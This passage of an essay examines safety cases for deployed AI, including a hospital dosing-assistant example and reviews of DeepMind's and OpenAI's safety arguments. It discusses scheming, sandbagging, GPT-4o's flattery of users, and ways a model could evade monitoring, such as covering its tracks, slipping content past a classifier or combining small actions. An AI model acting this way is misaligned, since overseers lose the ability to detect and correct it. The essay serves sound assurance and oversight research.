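OpenAI then changed its release checks. It added sycophancy tests and committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and poor behaviour as reasons to block a release. It can block one because of testers' impressions, even when user trials look good. It also planned to let some users try certain updates early and give direct feedback, and to publish the known limitations of smaller updates. Under these rules the testers' doubts about GPT-4o could have stopped its release, though someone would still have had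 to decide how much doubt was enough to block it.

### User reports as evidence

Users found both problems before the companies' evaluations did. They use the real product with its real settings, and in ways that no tester planned, such as leaving a session open overnight. Anthropic says that feedback sent from inside Claude Code and specific examples that people posted made it possible to find and fix the faults.

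But the number of complaints is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose a product has a million users, and 1 in 1,000 complains in an ordinary week. A fault that affects 2% of users and leads 5% of those to complain raises the total from 1,000 to 2,000. A news story that makes everyone twice as likely to complain raises it by the same amount. The people who complain are also not a random sample. Programmers who run the tool all day will notice a decline sooner than someone who uses it once a week, and people who have just read that Claude is getting worse may blame it for mistakes they would previously have ignored.

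A lack of complaints is also weak evidence of safety. Users can't report errors they don't notice, and many of the users GPT-4o flattered presumably pressed the thumbs-up button.

Session identifiers can help engineers check a complaint. When a user sent feedback identifiers for five bad sessions, Cherny read the transcripts and reported what he found in another post as bcherny. Every request had used high effort, so the lower default was not the cause. Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts, such as a version number or a list of software packages, while its answers were correct on the turns with deep reasoning. He suspected that the model was allocating too little reasoning to some turns, and suggested a setting that gives it a fixed allowance.

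The user had picked those five sessions because they went wrong, so we can't tell from them how often Claude answers correctly without reasoning. If it usually does, the missing reasoning explains less about the failures than it seems to. In the same discussion, one person reported that the setting made a huge difference, and another reported that the results were still poor. Anthropic would need a random sample of sessions with and without the setting to find out whether it helps.

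A version number helps identify the cause of a complaint. Anthropic fixed the caching bug in version 2.1.101, so the bug may explain a complaint about forgetfulness in an earlier version but not in a later one. InfoQ mentions a Reddit user who said that the length limit was still in the system prompt after Anthropic announced its removal. With the version number and a copy of the prompt, anyone could check whether that user was running an old version.

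The hospital should therefore ask nurses who report a wrong dose from the assistant to include the whole conversation, the time, the app version and a screenshot. Staff could then ask the assistant the same question 50 times through the app and 50 times through the API. If the app gives ten wrong answers and the API none, the product layer is the likely cause. The server logs show the total number of questions, which the hospital needs to calculate an error rate. Ten confirmed errors among 15,000 questions would be a much higher rate than ten among a million. The calculated rate would still be a minimum, since nurses will miss some errors.

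### When people rely on the output

The harm an error does also depends on how much people rely on the output. After good results in February, Vanik went from running one to three Claude Code sessions at a time to ten or more, many of which worked unsupervised for half an hour. When quality fell in March, all the sessions got worse together, and he could no longer check and correct them all. InfoQ quotes a user who similarly said that in automated work, a drop in quality may go unnoticed until several tasks later.

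Greater reliance on the software can outweigh an improvement in it. Suppose the hospital's assistant gives an excessive dose in one of every 1,000 replies and nurses catch 90% of these errors, so that one excessive dose reaches a child per 10,000 replies. A new version makes half as many errors. If nurses come to trust it and catch only 40% of them, three excessive doses reach a child per 10,000 replies.

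A reply that meets its specification can also lead to harm. Suppose a nurse asks for the largest single dose of the syrup for a 12 kg child, and the assistant correctly answers 120 mg. The child had that dose an hour ago on another ward. The nurse used to check the chart before giving any medicine, but stopped after months of reliable answers. As a result, the nurse gives the second dose too soon.

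A long conversation can do harm even if each reply is acceptable on its own. OpenAI says that by 2025 many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that its flattering update raised concerns about emotional over-reliance. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 referred the simulated user to outside help about equally often in the chat product. ChatGPT-4o's referrals peaked around the fourth of 20 turns and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's became more frequent towards the end. The two would count as equally safe under a specification that set only an average referral rate, but someone who had come to depend on ChatGPT-4o over a long conversation would have heard less and less about outside help.

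## What a safety case for a live AI service has to argue

Suppose the hospital wants to keep its assistant for the next three months and has to explain in writing why that is safe enough. It has put last month's 15,000 real questions to the current version, and pharmacists found no dose above the formulary limit in the replies. From this it wants to conclude that, over the three months, no more than 1 reply in 2,000 will show a nurse an excessive dose. It needs six premises:

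1. The test measures the claimed property, so the pharmacists would recognise an excessive dose however the assistant wrote it.
2. The tested version is the one the wards use, with the same weights, software, hardware and settings.
3. The test questions represent the ones nurses will ask.
4. The assistant does not behave differently because somebody is testing it.
5. The product layer brings the reply to the nurse without making it worse.
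6. All of this stays true when the service, the formulary or the nurses' habits change.

Whether 1 in 2,000 is safe enough is a further judgement, which depends on how harmful the errors are and how many of them nurses catch.

The argument can still hold if its premises are slightly wrong. At 95% confidence, the test supports an upper limit of 2 excessive doses in 10,000 replies, and the claim allows 5. If the pharmacists overlook one excessive dose in five, the limit rises to 2.5. If 0.2% of live questions are of kinds that nobody asked last month, and the assistant gets 5% of those wrong, that adds 1. If the tablets garble one dose in 10,000, that adds another 1. The total is then 4.5, which is still within the claim. If unfamiliar questions rise to 0.4%, the total is 5.5 and the argument fails, even though the software has not changed.

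The hospital may also be wrong about any of these figures. If it is 95% sure of each of the six premises, it would be about 74% sure that all six hold if the doubts were independent, and could be as little as 70% sure if they were not.

Suppose it has the following evidence:

| Premise | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Test measures the property | Pharmacists read every reply and caught 50 planted errors | Errors in wordings that nobody thought to plant |
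| Same version | Signed build record for the dose check | Anything about the weights, inference software and processors, which the host controls |
| Questions represent use | Last month's questions, in the nurses' own words | New wards, new medicines, seasonal illnesses |
| No effect from being tested | The questions carry no obvious signs of a test | A comparison of error rates in test and live replies |
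| Product layer | The test included the system prompt and the dose check | Any look at the tablets |
| Still true after changes | None | Everything |

Testing another 15,000 questions of the same kind would not fill any of the larger gaps in the evidence. The hospital could compare what the tablets display with the server log in a few hours, and this might well be the best use of its time. The host would have to supply most of the missing evidence about the version.

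### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the company's leading model. It addresses scheming, where a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argues that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and how people use and oversee it) and the ability to act as stealthily as a top human. DeepMind's tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. The company therefore does not have to show that the model's goals are good, which would be much harder.

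The argument needs to show only that the model lacks stealth or that it lacks awareness. This makes the argument stronger, unless both results could be wrong for the same reason. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure of each result. If the doubts are independent, the probability that the model lacks at least one of the abilities is 99%. If the only doubt in both cases is that the model may have sandbagged, meaning it deliberately did badly on the tests, the probability is still 90%. The assessor also has to believe that severe harm requires both abilities. If the assessor is 80% sure of that, the argument supports its conclusion with a probability of at most about 79%.

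In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the case using Assurance 2.0. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months. Each first read the case alone and wrote down their doubts, to avoid groupthink. They then divided up the work of checking the logic, modelling the system, looking for routes to severe harm and weighing the evidence. They also built three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not establish its conclusion.

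The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind. The company clarified the intent of its top claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers had to write their own description of the system and their own assessment of how critical it was. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing material.

Much of what was missing concerned the subject of the case. The top claim is about "AI model X in deployment Y", but the case fully defines neither X nor Y. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether X was the language model alone or included its tools, memory and safeguards. They drew up a plausible internal system with 11 components, including the software that assembles prompts, a memory store, a gateway to tools, monitors, and the people who approve actions. DeepMind's tests covered only one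 of these components, the language model. Y was "internal deployment", which could mean deployment within Google DeepMind or across the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Android and Chrome.

The other components can supply what the model lacks. A model that doesn't discover during a test how people monitor it might get that information from a live prompt or from notes it saved in an earlier session. It might also need less stealth if the surrounding software lets it combine many small actions that each look harmless. Until somebody defines the system and its environment, nobody can say whether the tested version is the one in use or whether the tests resemble that use.

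The reviewers judged the tests to be moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the measured abilities, and only weak evidence that it would lack them in real deployment. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to complete a task, so the reviewers counted the 11 as about three distinct tests. They found two of the five stealth tests informative, one that asked the model to cover its tracks and one that asked it to get prohibited content past a classifier. They counted two others as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. In one, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

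### Whether behavioural tests can be enough

Barrett and colleagues doubt that more tests of this kind would solve the problem. When a model fails a task, its behaviour alone may not show whether it lacks the ability or just didn't use it. They add that in other industries, systems capable of severe harm typically have to meet failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which nobody can establish by testing a system from outside. This comparison is less convincing, because one in a billion describes how often equipment fails, whereas DeepMind claims that a fixed model lacks an ability. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, is a more serious objection, because a model with enough awareness to be dangerous might also recognise why it should hide that awareness. DeepMind could reduce this doubt by training a copy of the model to do the tasks as well as it can and then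 testing the copy.

The reviewers also want evidence about how the company develops and oversees its models, as other safety-critical industries require. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, OpenAI has also argued that fixed tests, observation in real use and adversarial audits are more convincing together than any one alone. All three still examine behaviour, so combining them would only partly satisfy Barrett and colleagues.

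Another of DeepMind's premises is that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, from which it infers that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers answer with examples of uneven strength. Two are accidents in which nobody was trying to evade oversight. A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more, and Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through its eighth server. Knight's loss is also less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe economic harm. Société Générale, which they also mention, is a closer parallel. A junior trader there hid his positions from the bank, which lost €4.9 billion closing them in January 2008.

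Barrett and colleagues call DeepMind's tests thoughtful and its argument clear, and commend the company for publishing both. They also find DeepMind unusually open about the weaknesses of its case. DeepMind had already identified ten of the 20 defeaters they list, including sandbagging and the possibility that companies will oversee AI less closely than they oversee people. DeepMind still expected the case to hold in the near future, but did not explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. Barrett and colleagues do not report a reply from DeepMind.

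The reviewers judged the safety case by the standards for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one. If the case was a research exercise, it succeeded in one important respect, because six outsiders could find its doubtful premises by reading it.

It is less clear how much their formal method contributed. Many of the concerns had already come up during the first, unstructured reading, and team members with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted them more readily. The two who weighed the evidence with confirmation theory found the process valuable but did not find its outputs directly useful. Bloomfield also co-invented Assurance 2.0, so the team was not a neutral judge of it.

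### Keeping a case valid

DeepMind meant its case to cover immediate successors to the tested models for four months. Barrett and colleagues point out that during such a period a developer is working to improve planning, creativity and awareness of context, because customers want them. The case depends on the models lacking these abilities, among others. The reviewers want a safety case to state the model version, the use and the level of capability beyond which it no longer applies.

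The hospital has less control than DeepMind over such changes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that traditional cases assume an owner can freeze the configuration after certification. Someone who builds on another company's model may not be able to. Lee and colleagues therefore propose linking each claim to live measurements and updating the case as results come in.

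UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, has a well-developed version of this idea. Under the standard, first published in 2020 and in its third edition since 2023, developers define safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds tied to particular claims in the safety case. Crossing a threshold means that the claim is false or has lost its support, even if no accident has happened. For a driverless car, an indicator might be how often the software misses a pedestrian it should have recognised, with the threshold set at the rate assumed in the safety case.

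The hospital could monitor the share of unfamiliar questions, which its argument assumes to be 0.2%, or about seven of the 3,500 questions asked each week. If it reviews the case whenever a week has 14 or more unfamiliar questions, chance alone will cause a review less than once a year on average. If the true share doubles to 0.4%, each week has about a 54% chance of triggering a review, and the chance of at least one review within three weeks is about 90%. Counting excessive doses would reveal a change much more slowly, because the claim allows fewer than two a week and nurses will miss some of them.

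Choosing what to measure is harder than choosing the threshold, because an indicator can warn only about a premise that somebody wrote down. If the safety case never mentions the tablets' display, for example, nobody will measure it.

Staged release limits the harm when a premise turns out to be false. Suppose a new version gives an excessive dose in 1 reply in 100, and the hospital tries it for a week on one ward that asks 50 questions a day. The trial would produce 3.5 excessive doses on average, with a 97% chance of at least one, while using the version everywhere for that week would produce about 35. But the trial would be a poor check on the claim itself. A version that exceeded the dose limit once in 1,000 replies, twice the permitted rate, would still have about a 70% chance of getting through the week without an error. The hospital therefore has to keep measuring as it adds wards,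 and the pharmacists must check the replies so that the hospital knows when to stop the rollout.

OpenAI checked new safeguards before restoring access to its long-running internal model in July 2026. It replayed a small set of situations in which the model had taken misaligned actions. The new monitoring caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be of low severity. This is good evidence about failures the company already knew of but gives less assurance about new ones, so the monitoring has to continue after access returns.

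Tests on production systems, such as those Anthropic introduced after its serving faults, can support the premise that the live version matches the tested one. A safety case could make a mismatch a formal trigger for review, along with an update from the host, a change to the formulary, use in a new kind of ward or a serious incident. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should update their safety reports when something has materially undermined the original justification, for example when a model gains new tools.

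An expiry date on a safety case prompts a review even when nobody has noticed a change. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to covered models that the company has released and, in some cases, to models used internally that might circumvent oversight. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reassesses its model reports at least every six months. Six months could be much too long for a service whose host changes the model the following week, so an expiry date works best alongside events that trigger an earlier review.

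### English health standards and American change plans

England's two clinical safety standards for health IT divide the safety argument between the organisations that hold the evidence. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to keep a hazard log and produce a clinical safety case report. A Clinical Safety Officer, who must be a registered clinician, approves the report. Under DCB0160, the hospital or other organisation that deploys the system must do similar work and can draw on the manufacturer's report. NHS England is reviewing version 4.2 of DCB0129 and version 3.2 of DCB0160, which date from 2018, well before hospitals had chat assistants built on large language models.

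This division suits the six premises quite well. A manufacturer can show what it tested and which version it delivered. The hospital is better placed to find out what nurses ask, what appears on their tablets and whether they have stopped checking the chart.

The hospital in the example, however, built its assistant from a rented model, so it has to act as both manufacturer and deployer. The company that trained the model may never have intended it for healthcare and may not count as a manufacturer under DCB0129. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why those models are safe enough, but it does not cover downstream developers who build products on them. A hospital could therefore use a model that has a safety case from its developer and still have no argument that the developer's tests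 apply to the hospital's product.

Since December 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit legal authority to approve some changes to a medical device in advance, by authorising a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. The FDA completed its guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. Under the guidance, a plan should contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate.

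For a sepsis model, such a plan might let the manufacturer retrain on new patients every quarter, as long as each version still detects at least 80% of cases in a set of records kept out of training. The manufacturer commits to this test in advance, so it cannot lower the threshold when a new version fails. The plan would also have to require fresh test records, so that the manufacturer does not gradually fit the model to the old ones.

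The American approach better supports the premise that the safety argument still holds after changes, while the English one addresses local use more fully. The FDA reviews a change plan before authorising it, but only for software that counts as a medical device. The English standards cover health IT more broadly and rely on each organisation's own Clinical Safety Officer to approve its safety case.

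Neither solves the hospital's problem with its host. A change plan cannot cover an unannounced replacement of the model, because the manufacturer would not know what to describe or test. The hospital could instead require notice of changes in its contract, use a dated version of the model, and switch the assistant off if its daily comparison detects a substantial difference. It would still depend on the host to honour the contract.

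### OpenAI's safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company described full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that developers cannot predict.

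By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages, research, staff use and external release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. An internal advisory group may join the reviews, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

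Separate reviews are useful because the safety argument changes between stages. During training, OpenAI is less certain that a model is aligned, so it relies more on monitoring and on sandboxes with no live internet access. Once employees use the model for work, it has broader access, and safety depends more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. Proof that the training sandbox was secure would do little to show that an agent with access to employees' files is safe. A single review before public release would also come too late to prevent harm inside the company.

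OpenAI has arranged for outsiders to examine some of the relevant claims. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The company describes their work as complementing its safety cases, in a passage quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims:

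- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These claims draw on more kinds of evidence than DeepMind's case did, including how OpenAI trained the models and how they behaved in use. But the claims are not independent. If models can plan subversion without leaving detectable reasoning, then finding no subversion during internal use is much weaker evidence, because the monitors may have missed some attempts. Apollo should settle whether such planning is detectable before giving the other claims much weight.

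The assessors also have far better access than Barrett and colleagues had. OpenAI will provide unreleased models, training data, source code, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. If Apollo's only source for a claim is an OpenAI employee, it must get OpenAI's formal confirmation or establish the claim another way before publishing it.

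thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that these terms fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge, which was to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. That difference could affect the results. An assessor who chooses which records to open can look for problems that OpenAI has not considered, while one who receives selected records depends more on the company's judgement about what is relevant.

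### Criticisms of the method

Habli and colleagues count confirmation bias among the credible objections to safety cases. Barrett and colleagues tried to counter it by setting out to show that DeepMind's system was not safe to deploy. Their results suggest that this helps, although a reviewer who aims to find faults can also overstate them, as with the Knight Capital example.

Habli and colleagues also reject as false the objection that engineers only produce safety cases at the end of development. But Habli later co-authored *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which makes much the same complaint about frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues criticise what they call alignment safety cases, in which developers mostly argue at deployment that tests have found no unacceptable danger. By comparison, they argue, an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful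 decisions throughout its development, and testing it against bird strikes is only one step. They want AI developers to consider hazards before training begins, for example by changing the training to limit a model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons, or by asking whether a new architecture will make its reasoning harder to read.

Feakins and colleagues add that developers justify using safety cases by pointing to their success in other industries. This justification fails if the developers leave out the methods those industries use. The point is sound, but earlier work by Habli and colleagues also weakens the evidence for that success. They found that the main study of whether assurance cases are effective relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. A safety argument made late can also be sound, because if a model cannot do something dangerous, that remains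 true however carelessly its developer trained it.

Some of their technical criticisms apply more widely. They object that a published template for AI safety cases attaches evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. Barrett and colleagues found the same fault in DeepMind's case. Such a gap is easy to miss in a diagram, and the missing argument is often the explanation of why a test result applies to the live system.

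The two groups differ more over arguments against safety. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues suggested reviewing "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous, alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. But the counter-cases in the DeepMind review served a similar purpose and produced some of the review's most useful objections, though they aimed only to show that the safety case had not proved its claim.

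Others doubt that developers should write safety cases at all. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that the format harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Dillon Bowen and colleagues have objected that a developer can stop testing once it has one compelling case. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, and that military engineers keep reassessing equipment until it is retired. This is a fair description of good practice, but it does not show that an AI company will follow it when under pressure to release a model, which is the situation that worries the critics.

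In *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases can demonstrate safety to decision-makers and help companies meet their safety commitments to governments. Test results alone might not do this, since a regulator would still have to work out what the developer thinks they prove. A written argument gives the regulator a particular premise to dispute. OpenAI's decision to document training runs also partly answers the complaint that developers start too late.

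It is still unknown whether safety cases prevent more harm than the same money spent in other ways. Habli and colleagues say the fair comparison is with rival approaches, such as detailed compulsory standards. Engineers can rarely make this comparison for nuclear plants, because each project is expensive and serious accidents are rare. AI developers release models several times a year and see many minor failures. If they published each case's premises and later recorded which had failed, researchers could check how often the case had identified the weak point in advance, and whether a fixed list of required tests would have done better.
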